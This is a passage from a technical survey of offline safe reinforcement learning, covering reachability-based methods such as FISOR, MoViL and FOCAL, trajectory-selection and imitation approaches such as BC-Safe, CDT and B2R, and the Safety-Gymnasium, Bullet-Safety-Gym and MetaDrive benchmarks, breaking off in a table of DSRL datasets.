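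The ablations suggest that each part of the method matters. Replacing $V_h$ with $V_c$ on eight robot tasks cut the average reward from 0.39 to −0.03, and the cost still exceeded the limit on two of those tasks. On six car tasks, the average normalised cost was 0.53 for the full method. It rose to 2.27 with a simpler Gaussian policy in place of the diffusion model, and to 4.09 when training gave no weight to transitions outside the feasible region, which left the agent with no examples of how to recover.

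Reachability alone did not produce these results. Zheng and colleagues also adapted an online reachability method that trains its policy and safety values together, using a multiplier. Even after tuning, the method's average reward was slightly negative on all three groups of tasks, and its cost on the eight robot tasks averaged 17 times the limit. Separating the learning problems seems to matter at least as much as the choice of value function.

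### What happens when the data records only a binary cost

In FISOR's stand-in for $h$, which is −1 for safe states and $M = 25$ for unsafe ones, the choice of 25 looks arbitrary, but it has consequences. Let $T$ be the number of steps until a policy first enters the hazard, with $\gamma^T = 0$ if it never does. Working through the Bellman target gives the policy's value as

$$V_h(s) = -1 + (M+1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T\big].$$

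The test $V_h \le 0$ therefore limits the discounted probability of ever entering the hazard to $1/(M+1)$. With $M = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state passes even if a violation is certain, as long as it is at least 325 steps away. An action also passes if it has a 3.8 percent chance of entering the hazard on the next step and is safe otherwise. With $M = 1$, which Zheng and colleagues used in a separate imitation experiment, the thresholds would be 69 steps and about 50 percent. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted value was near zero, which a designer can check without running the policy. But $M$ also determines how much risk the supposedly hard constraint allows.

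The formula also changes the explanation for FISOR's advantage over $V_c$. With a binary cost, $V_h$ also has a floor, at −1. It differs from $V_c$ in practice because its boundary lies a little above the floor, so network errors can fall on either side of the boundary. A cost critic with a small, well-chosen positive threshold might recover some of the benefit.

Expectile regression makes the feasibility estimate more cautious. Suppose half of the logged actions in a state enter the hazard on the next step and the other half are permanently safe. The dangerous actions have $Q_h = 24.74$ and the safe ones have $Q_h = -1$. With $\tau = 0.9$, $V_h$ is 1.57, so the state counts as infeasible. With these values, a state counts as infeasible whenever more than about 27 percent of its logged actions are dangerous.

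In the four-route example, the start state would count as infeasible if half the logged trips went Through. The agent would still take Around, because Through would get almost no weight. But if the dataset also contained trips that took Door, the agent would not favor Door over Around, since both would have a $Q_h$ of −1 and the rule for infeasible states ignores reward. Wrongly classifying the start state as infeasible would then lower the agent's return without making it less safe.

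A different problem arises inside the hazard, where $h(s) = 25$ and the maximum in the Bellman target is therefore 25 whatever the agent does next. All actions then have the same $Q_h$ and the same weight, so the policy copies the data. Leaving quickly does not lower $V_h$, because the worst violation has already happened. It does lower $V_c$, because each further step in the hazard adds cost. Zheng and colleagues began with $V_c$ in the objective for infeasible states and then replaced it with $V_h$.

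### Control barrier functions

FISOR treats all actions with $Q_h \le 0$ as equally permissible until the reward distinguishes them. A control barrier function instead makes the agent slow its approach as its margin shrinks. It is a function $B(s)$ that is non-negative on a safe set, such that from every state in that set some action satisfies

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B.$$

The condition lets the margin shrink, but only in proportion to what is left, so it never becomes negative.

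For the vehicle, $B = 10 - x - v^2/2$ works. With acceleration $u$, the margin changes at the rate $-v(1+u)$. At position 4 and speed 3, the margin is 1.5, and with $\alpha = 1$ the condition requires $u \le -0.5$, so the vehicle must use at least half its maximum braking. At position 0 and the same speed, it may still accelerate at up to 0.83. When the margin reaches zero, it must brake fully. A safety filter can enforce the condition by replacing a proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies it.

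In 2025, Tabbara and Sibai trained a neural control barrier function on offline data to score the safety of states. They included a conservative term that lowers the score of states reached by randomly chosen actions, which addresses a gap in FISOR. FISOR avoids unlogged actions while it trains $Q_h$, but at deployment it uses $Q_h$ to rank newly generated actions, some of which may be unlike any in the data. Nothing in FISOR's training makes $Q_h$ err on the side of rating those actions as dangerous.

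Tao and colleagues (2025) also use reachability in their method, which lowers the reward values of generated unsafe actions. They use reachability values to label data as safe or unsafe over the long term, and train the generator and a safety classifier on those labels. Any mistake in the estimated region therefore makes some labels wrong.

### From a hard boundary to a cost budget

A hard boundary doesn't help when some cost is acceptable or unavoidable. In March 2026, *Beyond Hard Constraints* extended reachability to cumulative limits by adding the remaining budget $\delta$ to the state. A state is feasible for that budget if $V_c^*(s) \le \delta$, and the agent may take any action with $Q_c^*(s,a) \le \delta$. The budget is usually positive, so learned cost values can fall on either side of it, which removes much of the difficulty of using $V_c$ as a boundary.

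In a deterministic environment, the new budget is $(\delta - c)/\gamma$, where the division compensates for discounting. Random outcomes need a different rule. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent has a budget of 0.2. A free action leads to a safe state nine times in ten and otherwise to a state where a further cost of 2 is unavoidable. Its expected cost is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.18$, so the agent may take it. The simple rule would leave a budget of 0.22 either way, and in the unlucky state no action would fit. The paper uses

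$$\delta' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

which leaves 0.02 after the lucky outcome and 2.02 after the unlucky one. Some action is then always available, and the paper proves that the expected total cost stays within the original limit if the cost values are exact. But the rule gives an unlucky agent a larger budget, so it doesn't bound the cost of any single episode.

During training, the algorithm pairs each logged transition with a random budget large enough to permit it, then runs implicit Q-learning on states that include this budget. One policy can therefore work with many cost limits. The algorithm kept average cost within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, with average rewards of 0.38 and 0.58 on the two groups of robot tasks and 0.69 on driving. On one button-pressing task, the average normalised cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some of the results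 in that average must have been far above the limit.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* also includes a test on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the most congested fifth of scenarios, the recorded captains had close encounters at a rate of 0.30. The learned policy reduced this to 0.26 and reached its destination in 88 percent of trials. A competing method reduced it to 0.11 but never reached the destination. The other ships in the simulator replay their recorded paths and can't react, so the result is weak evidence of how captains would respond to the policy.

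### Removing doomed states one step at a time

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the value function with a sequence of yes-or-no classifiers. Their method, MoViL, starts with $K_0$, the set of all states outside the hazard, and repeatedly removes states that have no action leading back into the set:

$$K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \{s : \text{some action surely leads to a state in } K_k\}.$$

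$K_k$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Under full braking, the vehicle at position 4 and speed 4 moves to 7.5, 10 and 11.5 in three steps of one time unit each. Its starting state is therefore in $K_1$ and $K_2$ but not in $K_3$. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the true feasible region under mild conditions. Their labels are always 0 or 1, so discounting can't make a distant hazard look small.

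With offline data, the classifier estimates how often the logged actions in a state lead back into the previous set, and MoViL keeps the state if that share is at least 10 percent. A wrongly removed state would also make its predecessors look unsafe, so MoViL keeps any recorded state that was followed by $k$ safe steps. If the environment is deterministic and the classifiers never overestimate the share by 10 points or more, the learned region contains no doomed states. In a random environment, the same rule could keep a state in which every action fails nine times out of ten. A separate, stricter check at deployment requires a predicted safety of at least 0.99 for an action copied from good trajectories. If the action falls short, the agent takes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, even if that candidate also fails the check.

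The feasible region of a simulated car moving at constant speed around a circular obstacle can be calculated numerically, which allows a direct test of learned regions. Wang and Zhang trained on 200,000 transitions and compared the learned regions at 60,000 states.

| Method | Overlap with the true region | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
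| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% |

MoViL was more accurate overall, but FISOR's only errors were marking safe states as unsafe. FISOR's map might well be better for a hazard that destroys the vehicle.

Wang and Zhang link FISOR's conservatism to its discounted values, whose zero level need not match the true boundary. Discounting alone would have the opposite effect. From a feasible state, some policy keeps $h$ at or below zero forever, so every term in the discounted target is also at or below zero, and the exact solution would never reject that state. The expectile is a more likely cause. The logged steering was random or at full lock, so many logged actions near the obstacle were dangerous and would have raised $V_h$. Zheng and colleagues had found that a smaller $\tau$ shrinks the learned region, which they considered acceptable because it favours safety.

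### A less fragile way to extract the policy

Keswani and colleagues keep FISOR's safety values but change how the policy uses them. FISOR's weights are exponential, so with $\alpha_1 = 3$ an error of 1 in the estimated advantage multiplies an action's weight by 20. Clipping the weights limits this effect but gives the same weight to all the actions with the highest estimated advantages. Their method, FOCAL, copies the logged action but shifts it to raise estimated reward if the state looks feasible, or to lower estimated danger if it doesn't. They prove that the variance of this update grows only linearly with the variance of the error in the values, while the variance with unclipped exponential weights grows exponentially with the error in the advantage.

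FOCAL also generates actions from random codes, and it favours more typical actions near the boundary by narrowing the range of the codes, by up to a factor of ten, as $V_h$ rises from −1. It generates 16 proposals, keeps those with $Q_h \le 0$, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. On a task in which a car must reach goals, FOCAL exceeded the cost limit by 36 to 63 percent with three fixed ranges, but stayed at 0.80 times the limit with the adaptive range and earned a similar reward. FOCAL generates each action in a single pass and took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

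The table compares both November 2026 methods with FISOR, giving the average normalised reward followed by the average normalised cost. The two papers used different limits and some different tasks, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Tasks and cost limit | FISOR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium robots, limit 10 | 0.33 / 0.39 | FOCAL 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym robots, limit 5 | 0.39 / 0.10 | FOCAL 0.54 / 0.17 |
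| Driving, limit 5 | 0.36 / 0.25 | FOCAL 0.35 / 0.70 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym robots, limit 10 | 0.43 / 0.17 | MoViL 0.56 / 0.04 |
| Driving, limit 10 | 0.40 / 0.38 | MoViL 0.58 / 0.03 |

FOCAL showed a gain only on the robot tasks. On the driving tasks, its cost was nearly three times FISOR's for about the same reward. MoViL achieved higher reward and lower cost than FISOR.

### How close is "zero violation" to zero?

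FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL are all designed to avoid all violations, but the benchmark counts them as safe if their average cost stays under a positive limit. The average cost was zero to two decimal places on seven of 26 tasks for FISOR, ten of 26 for FOCAL and five of 17 for MoViL. On one task in which a car pushes a box, FISOR counted as safe with a total cost of about 9 per episode.

FISOR's costs were also higher when others reported them. FISOR doesn't use the cost limit in training, so its total costs should be similar whatever limit the test applies. On the driving task with easy roads and dense traffic, Zheng and colleagues reported a cost of 0.25 times a limit of 5, or about 1.3 per episode. Wang and Zhang's comparison reported 1.26 times a limit of 10, or 12.6 per episode, and doesn't explain the tenfold difference.

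The learned boundary is often wrong. Keswani and colleagues compared FOCAL's judgment of each action it executed with what happened in the rest of the episode. On three robot tasks, FOCAL had judged the action feasible at 12.5 to 25.7 percent of the steps that preceded or coincided with a violation, although later actions may have caused some of these violations. It also judged 22 to 32 percent of the safe steps infeasible. The figures imply that about a sixth of the steps on one of the tasks, in which a car drives in circles, were followed by a violation, but the main results list zero cost for that task.

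Where errors occur matters more than how common they are. Suppose the vehicle's reward increases with speed and its estimate of $V_h$ is 0.5 too low. At position 4 it will accept speeds up to 3.61 instead of 3.46, and at 3.61 it can't stop before 10.5. The same error at speed 1 would do no harm. A policy that maximises reward inside the region tends to move towards the edge, where it is most exposed to optimistic errors. FISOR and FOCAL each train two copies of $Q_h$ and use the higher estimate, which helps only when the copies don't share the error.

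Data near the edge is therefore valuable, even though it comes from dangerous behaviour. Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL on only the lowest-cost fifth of trajectories. The retrained version had no violations on the three tasks they tried, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on a simulated ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 on a hopping robot, and barely changed on a running robot. The trajectories they kept still included some violations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with no violations in the data.

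The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Keswani and colleagues write that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states at deployment, and suggest using uncertainty estimates to penalise actions that the data covers poorly. Zheng and colleagues concede that FISOR does not always reach zero violations, and that random disturbances could degrade its estimates. They also note that FISOR's constraint applies only at states in the dataset. The constraint carries over to deployment if the policy visits no state much more often than the data does, but they describe enforcing this condition as a longstanding problem in offline learning.

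## Choosing which trajectories to imitate

The constrained methods described so far learn to predict future cost or danger, and small errors in those predictions can make an agent reckless or timid. The total cost of a recorded trajectory needs no prediction, because anyone can add it up. The simplest way to use this is to delete every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit and train a policy to copy the rest. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues call this method BC-Safe, where BC stands for behaviour cloning. It maximises

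$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D,\; C(\tau) \le l}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total cost and $l$ is the cost limit. The method has no critic, so it never estimates the value of an untried action.

In the four-route example with a limit of 0.2, BC-Safe deletes every trip that takes the Through route and copies the Around route, for a return of 7.29. Like CPQ, it misses the mixture with a return of 7.632, because it applies the limit to each trip rather than to the average.

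BC-Safe also ignores reward among the trajectories it keeps, so it copies slow safe trips as faithfully as fast ones. More seriously, it can't combine the good parts of different trajectories. Suppose a task has two stages, each with a safe option and a hazardous one, and every logged trip takes the hazard in exactly one stage. With a cost limit below 1, BC-Safe discards the whole dataset. A cost critic can still find a route that is safe in both stages, even though no logged trip took it. It can learn that the safe option in the second stage leads to no further cost, and then that the safe option in the first stage leads to the start of the second.

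Liu and colleagues found that BC-Safe met most cost limits but earned low rewards. Filtering can also make a policy less safe. In simulated driving on hard roads with sparse traffic, BC-Safe's cost was 3.25 times the limit, compared with 1.8 times for a policy that imitated every trajectory. This may be because the filtered dataset is smaller and has fewer examples of recovering from trouble.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

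Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the unsafe trajectories but tell the policy which ones they are. A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences. *CORMA* (2026) describes how the Constrained Decision Transformer, or CDT, uses one. Each logged step gets two labels, the reward and the cost that the trajectory went on to collect:

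$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k, \qquad C_t = \sum_{k \ge t} c_k.$$

The network learns to predict the logged action from the last few states, actions and labels. At deployment, the user sets the first pair of labels to the total reward and cost they want. After each step, the system subtracts what the agent has just received:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

One trained policy can therefore serve several cost limits.

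Suppose the labels in the four-route example are each trip's discounted return and cost. Through then has the pair (9, 1) and Around has (7.29, 0), and a user who asks for either pair should get the matching route. No trip has the pair (9, 0), and if a user asks for it, the training objective doesn't determine which of the two targets the network should miss. The network may match the reward and take Through. After the crossing, the remaining cost target is then −1, which never occurs in training, so the later actions are unpredictable too. Asking for (8.1, 0), which Door would deliver, doesn't help either, because no logged trip shows how to take Door.

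In the benchmark, CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe on most tasks, but its average cost on the robot tasks slightly exceeded the limit. Later tests cast doubt on how well the cost target controls the policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained CDT on eight tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons. CDT exceeded the limit on all eight at every cost target they tried, down to a fifth of the limit, and its actual cost barely changed with the target. Across 15 tasks, it met the limit on only seven, even with the safest target for each task.

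### A cost limit is not a target

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attributes CDT's failures to its treating the reward and cost labels alike. A reward target is a goal, and missing it only lowers performance. A cost limit separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, so any cost below the limit is fine. CDT, however, treats the limit as a value to match. If the user asks for a cost of 10, the network imitates trajectories with a cost of about 10, which may be few and include some of the riskiest acceptable behaviour.

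Their method, B2R, first deletes trajectories over the limit, as BC-Safe does. It then shifts the cost labels of each remaining trajectory by a constant:

$$C'_t = C_t + \big(l - C(\tau)\big).$$

If the limit is 10 and a trajectory incurs a cost of 3 on its second step and 1 on its third, its labels before the first four steps are 4, 4, 1 and 0. The shift turns them into 10, 10, 7 and 6, so they now give how much of the limit remains rather than the cost still to come. Every safe trajectory starts at 10, so the network learns from all of them what to do when the user sets a limit of 10.

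Since the first cost label is now always the same, it carries no information. B2R is in effect BC-Safe with a reward target and a running count of the budget. It is less flexible than CDT because the filter and the shift both depend on the limit, so changing the limit requires retraining.

Su and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simplified driving task that rewards speed but assigns a cost to speeds above 10. A policy trained only on trajectories at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often exceeded the limit. B2R, which also learned from slower trajectories, drove smoothly and stayed safely below it.

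B2R met the cost limit on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks, with results averaged over three limits. On the robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, its average reward was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for BC-Safe and 0.54 for CDT. Of the three methods, only CDT had an average cost over the limit. Two of B2R's three failures were on tasks in which a car drives in circles. Its cost on those tasks was about twice the limit, and BC-Safe also failed both.

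The accompanying theorem offers little extra assurance. It bounds the chance of exceeding the limit in an episode of $H$ steps by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\delta - \sigma H)^2}{2 H C_{\max}^2}\right),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step, $\sigma$ bounds the expected error in the agent's implicit cost prediction at each step, and the total predicted cost is at least $\delta/2$ below the limit. These assumptions already contain most of what a designer would want to prove. The bound is also loose. With 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 and costs of up to 1 per step, even an agent that correctly predicts no cost at all gets a guarantee of only 71 percent.

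### Generating the missing trajectories

Filters and labels can use only recorded trajectories. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call a dataset tempting if the policy that generated it earns more reward than the best safe policy, which is possible only by exceeding the cost limit. They call it conservative if that policy has both lower cost and lower reward than the best safe one. They first tried giving more weight to low-cost, high-reward data. This worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but not when it was tempting, because such data were missing.

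OASIS generates new data instead. It trains a diffusion model on short stretches of logged trajectories, each labelled with its reward and cost. The model then starts from a logged state and produces a sequence of states to match a requested reward and cost. A second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and other networks estimate the rewards and costs. In the two-stage task, the model could join the clean first half of one trip to the clean second half of another.

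OASIS ends by training BCQ-Lagrangian on the generated data, so it still uses a cost critic but trains it on better data. On tempting datasets for six simulated robot tasks, OASIS was the only one of nine methods to keep its average cost within the limit on all six. BCQ-Lagrangian trained on the original data had average costs 2.0 to 5.2 times the limit across the six tasks. FISOR met the limit on five tasks, but OASIS got more reward on four of those and the same on the other.

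OASIS's margins were thin, however. The spread over three runs implies that on at least two of the six tasks, at least one run exceeded the limit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations remains hard to reach with imperfect data. The generated transitions must also be physically possible, but a fixed dataset gives no way to try them out.

### A certificate for the training set

BC-Safe needs the total cost of every trajectory, which assumes someone has written down a cost function. Haroon and Fleming study the case where people can only say which of two short clips looks safer and, occasionally, whether a whole episode went over the limit.

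Their method first learns a safety value $V(s)$ from about 1,000 comparisons. It models the probability that clip A is the safer one as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(V_A - V_B)\big)},$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the sums of $V$ over the states in each clip. If the sums are 3 and 1, the model gives clip A an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts $V$ until these probabilities fit the answers. The score of a trajectory is then the average of $V$ over its states. Individual values are noisy, because the comparisons constrain only sums, but averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of the noise.

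The next step is to decide how high a score must be for a trajectory to be kept. A labeller marks whether each of 200 randomly chosen trajectories exceeded the limit. The algorithm starts with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15 percent of trajectories, and tests whether more than a fraction $\alpha$ of them could be unsafe. If labels like those observed would have a probability of at most $\delta$ in that case, the threshold passes and the algorithm tries a looser one. It stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

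About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15 percent. If exactly 30 do, the first threshold passes when at most four of them are unsafe. A selection with a true unsafe rate of 10 percent would pass about 82 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 20 percent would pass only about 26 percent of the time. Certification is therefore likely only if the true unsafe rate is well below the certified limit.

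If the first threshold fails, the algorithm certifies nothing and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. When even the safest available selection is more than 25 percent unsafe, the chance of a certificate is at most 10 percent, however many labels the designer collects. The last step is to clone the selected trajectories, whether or not the selection is certified.

Haroon and Fleming prove that

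$$P(\text{a threshold passes and the selection's unsafe share exceeds } \alpha) \le \delta.$$

This doesn't mean a given certificate is 90 percent reliable. On a simulated ant, the procedure issued a certificate in under 1 percent of repeated draws of the labels, and all of those certificates were wrong. They recommend reading each certificate alongside an estimate of how often the procedure would issue one.

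The guarantee also covers only the training set, not the policy trained on it. On a swimming robot task, 14.5 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the 25 percent target, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. Even though BC-Safe trains only on safe trajectories, its cloned policy had a cost of 37 on the same task. A cloned policy's mistakes can take it into states that the selected trajectories never visit.

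The full procedure and BC-Safe met the limit on the same 12 of 15 tasks. The procedure certified its selections on only four tasks, so eight of its 12 successes came from uncertified selections. It often earned less reward than BC-Safe on the navigation tasks, and its reward was about zero on one button-pressing task.

In tests of the finished policies, the estimated chance of exceeding the limit in an episode was about 22 percent for this method, 24 percent for BC-Safe and 63 percent for a policy cloned from all the data.

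The comparisons contributed less than one might expect, since a classifier trained only on the 200 yes-or-no labels kept 11 of 15 tasks within the limit. Their main advantage is that they leave all 200 labels free for checking the selection. In every experiment, the benchmark's cost function supplied the answers, some with added noise, so nobody has yet shown how well the method works with human judges.

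A certified selection can improve other learners. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on certified data from the four tasks, all 36 runs met the limit, including runs on two navigation tasks where CDT trained on the full data had exceeded it by nearly 50 percent. With a looser target of $\alpha = 0.40$, CDT exceeded the limit at least once on every certified navigation task, while the plain clone was safe in 22 of 24 cases. Conditioning a policy on high reward steers it toward the unsafe minority of trajectories, which a clone largely averages over.

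### Single transitions or whole trajectories?

Selecting whole trajectories discards a lot of harmless data. On nine tasks, Haroon and Fleming tested whether a method could instead keep all the data and give more weight to good transitions. They weighted each transition by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is an advantage computed from a safety value and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. They also used exact values taken from the benchmark's costs, to rule out errors in the learned value as the cause of any failure.

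| Use of the data | Tasks within the limit, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Weighted transitions, exact cost of each step | 2 |
| Weighted transitions, exact discounted future cost | 1 |
| Weighted transitions, value learned from comparisons | 7 |
| Trajectories selected by the learned value | 8 |
| Trajectories selected by their true cost | 8 |

On a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 20, the exact values led to costs of 235 and 297. Haroon and Fleming conclude that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and that weighting single transitions breaks up that sequence.

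Another of their tests supports this well. They cut the trajectories into segments, kept the segments that were safe according to the true costs, and cloned those. The policies met the limit on only two of 15 tasks. The braking vehicle from the previous section suggests why. If a segment shows the vehicle speeding towards the hazard but ends before the vehicle arrives, the segment has no cost and the filter keeps it. A filter on whole trajectories would remove the approach along with the crash.

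Weighting transitions did work on some tasks in the table. The learned value met the limit on seven of the nine, partly because it falls as a violation approaches and so gives earlier warning than the cost of a single step. But its reward on the running robot was only 544, compared with 1,866 for selection. Another exact value, which also took account of the action, met the limit on five tasks. How the weights use the value clearly matters as well.

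Weighting safe actions more heavily can fail on long trips, as a small model shows. An agent walks down a corridor of $T$ steps and chooses a safe or a risky action at each. In a share $q$ of the logged trips, every action is safe. In the rest, the agent takes the safe action with probability $p$ at each step. With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, 76 percent of the actions at each step are safe. A policy cloned from all the data chooses each action independently, so it completes ten steps safely only 6 percent of the time, although more than 20 percent of the logged trips do so. If safe actions get 20 times the weight of risky ones, the cloned policy succeeds on 86 percent of ten-step trips but only 21 percent of 100-step trips. The weight needed for a given level of safety grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. A policy cloned only from the fully safe trips stays safe at any length.

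The corridor example supports selecting whole trajectories less than it appears to, because deleting every risky transition would also work there. Bounded weights fail because they never remove the risky actions completely. On real tasks, the action that makes failure unavoidable often has no cost of its own, and in those cases deleting the transitions that have a cost isn't enough.

Haroon and Fleming report an exception. Before testing different weights, they predicted that none would meet the cost limit of 25 on three difficult navigation tasks. On two, the lowest costs were 29 and 42, as predicted. On the third, PointGoal1, where a simple robot must reach goals among hazards, sharpening the weights reduced the cost from 30.5 to 16.4. The reward fell from 17.5 to 10.8 but was still higher than the 7.5 from selection. Weighting was therefore the better choice on that task for a designer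 who cares only about staying within the limit, though selection left a wider margin, with a cost of 8.8.

### Learning from examples of what to avoid

Sometimes the only safety information available is a record of failures, such as accidents. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts from 50 unwanted trajectories, which earn high rewards but violate the constraints, and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. Neither set records rewards or costs.

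SafeMIL learns a cost function by comparing groups of 128 short clips, and trains it to give the unwanted group a higher average total cost than the unlabelled group. It compares groups because a single unlabelled trajectory may be just as bad as an unwanted one. If only 5 percent of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a random group of 128 still contains at least one safe trajectory 99.9 percent of the time. The proof that larger groups give more reliable comparisons assumes that all unwanted trajectories have similar costs. Otherwise, one safe trajectory may not lower the unlabelled group's average below that of the unwanted group.

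SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled trajectories, weighting each by $\exp(-\hat{C}(\tau)/\beta)$, where $\hat{C}$ is its estimated total cost. Burnwal and colleagues measured how far the policy's cost exceeded that of COptiDICE, which they trained with the true rewards and costs. Over six tasks, SafeMIL's median result was 3.7 times better than the best alternative. On the simulated ant, its excess was 0.9, against 26 for the next best method. It did worse when a robot had to circle close to a boundary, where its excess was 39, against 5 for the best alternative. On a button-pressing task, it did no better than copying every trajectory.

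These figures don't show whether the policies were safe, because COptiDICE is a poor standard. It met the cost limit on only two of 15 tasks in Haroon and Fleming's tests. SafeMIL also provides some evidence against the case for whole trajectories. When Burnwal and colleagues weighted single transitions instead, safety and reward were about the same on the two tasks they tried, including PointGoal1.

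A successor by the same researchers goes back to a cost critic. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, learn a cost function from 50 unwanted trajectories and a larger set with high rewards and varied costs. An additional loss gives nearby steps of the same trajectory similar internal representations, which lowered costs on most tasks. They then train a cost critic $Q_c$ on the learned costs and a policy that minimises

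$$-\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s_0, \pi(s_0))\right].$$

The first term trains the policy to imitate the data, which keeps rewards high if the rewards in the data are high. The second steers the policy away from actions that resemble the unwanted ones, and its weight $\alpha$ rises when the policy looks riskier than the data.

OSIL's average safety score over six tasks was nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative's. On the velocity-limited robots, it did almost as well with learned costs as with the true ones. On the boundary-circling task, its safety declined as the number of unwanted examples fell from 50 to 5, but it still outperformed the alternatives. It also outperformed them when 20 percent of the examples were mislabelled.

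But the examples have to cover the kinds of danger that matter. When the unwanted set consisted of trajectories with high costs but low rewards, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. Burnwal and colleagues point out that an agent can earn a low reward in many ways, such as standing still or going in circles, and 50 examples can't represent them all. They also warn that the agent may not learn to avoid a danger missing from the examples.

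### When selection must fail

Selection needs trajectories that are safe from beginning to end, and these can be very rare in long tasks. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of entering a hazard, only about one in 23,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps avoids hazards entirely. The share of safe trajectories is much higher in the benchmark datasets, at 9 to 52 percent according to Haroon and Fleming, because a careful policy tends to be careful throughout an episode. Logs from a single careless operator might contain no safe episodes.

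Even a fair number of safe trajectories may not be enough to learn a safe policy by imitation. On two of the 15 tasks, pressing buttons and circling near a boundary, a policy cloned from the truly safe trajectories had costs of 33 and 44 against a limit of 25. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to the contents of the datasets, since no selection they tried worked. But the budget-based method in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, which uses a cost critic, kept its average cost within its limits on all 38 benchmark tasks, including these two. The limits may have differed, but the comparison suggests that the datasets contain useful information that selecting trajectories can't extract, possibly spread across parts of different trajectories, as in the two-stage task.

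Random outcomes cause a failure that no filter on total cost can detect. Suppose 90 percent of logged trips go Through, and half of those have zero cost by luck. BC-Safe with a limit of 0.2 keeps these lucky trips along with the trips Around, so 82 percent of the trips it copies go Through. The cloned policy has an expected cost of 0.41, about twice the limit, even though every trajectory in its training set had zero cost. Even a perfect certificate would show no unsafe trajectories among those selected. CDT fails in the same way when a user asks for zero cost, because it can't distinguish a safe choice from a lucky one. A cost critic averages over lucky and unlucky trips, so with enough data it would correctly estimate the cost of Through at 0.5.

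## Benchmarks with hazards and how their scores are computed

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far in the same three simulators (Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive), usually on the DSRL collection of datasets. Whether a published score supports a claim of safety depends on the hazards in these simulators and on how the scoring rules reduce thousands of steps to two numbers.

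### Circles, speed limits and simulated roads

Safety-Gymnasium is a rebuilt and extended version of Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. In its navigation tasks, a small robot called Point or a two-wheeled one called Car moves across a flat floor marked with circles. The circles are not solid, so the robot can drive through them. Each step inside a circle adds a cost of 1, but the episode continues and the robot can still collect its reward on the other side. In the four-route example, the route called Through crosses a hazard of this kind.

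In the Goal task, the robot must reach a target, and a new target appears each time it succeeds. In Button, it must press whichever of four buttons is lit, and pressing the wrong one or touching a moving block also incurs a cost. In Push, it must push a box to a target. In Circle, it earns reward for moving fast around a large circle, parts of which lie beyond a boundary it must not cross. Each task has two levels, and the second is harder.

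The robot has no map. For each type of object, it gets 16 readings, one per direction, which increase as the nearest object in that direction gets closer. In Goal, the Point robot's observation has 60 numbers: 12 from motion sensors and 16 each for the target, the hazards and the fragile vases. The robot can therefore detect a hazard before entering it. In the first level of Circle, the observation has only 28 numbers, 12 from motion sensors and 16 for the circle, so the robot has to infer from the circle readings where the boundary is.

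Safety-Gymnasium also has five speed-limit tasks, in which simulated animals and walking robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for every time step above the limit. The hazard region here is a range of speeds, and the agent can leave it by slowing down.

Bullet-Safety-Gym has shorter episodes and two tasks, Run and Circle, each available for a ball, a car, a drone and an ant. Chemingui and colleagues describe Run as moving quickly between two boundaries within a speed limit, and Circle as following a circular path inside a restricted region. In MetaDrive, a car drives on easy, medium or hard roads in sparse, average or dense traffic, so some of the hazards are moving cars. It incurs costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

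### Collecting the DSRL datasets

Liu and colleagues released DSRL in 2023 and published a journal version in 2024. It contains 75,207 trajectories from 38 tasks.

| Simulator | Tasks | Longest episode, in steps | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 500 or 1,000 | 40,310 |
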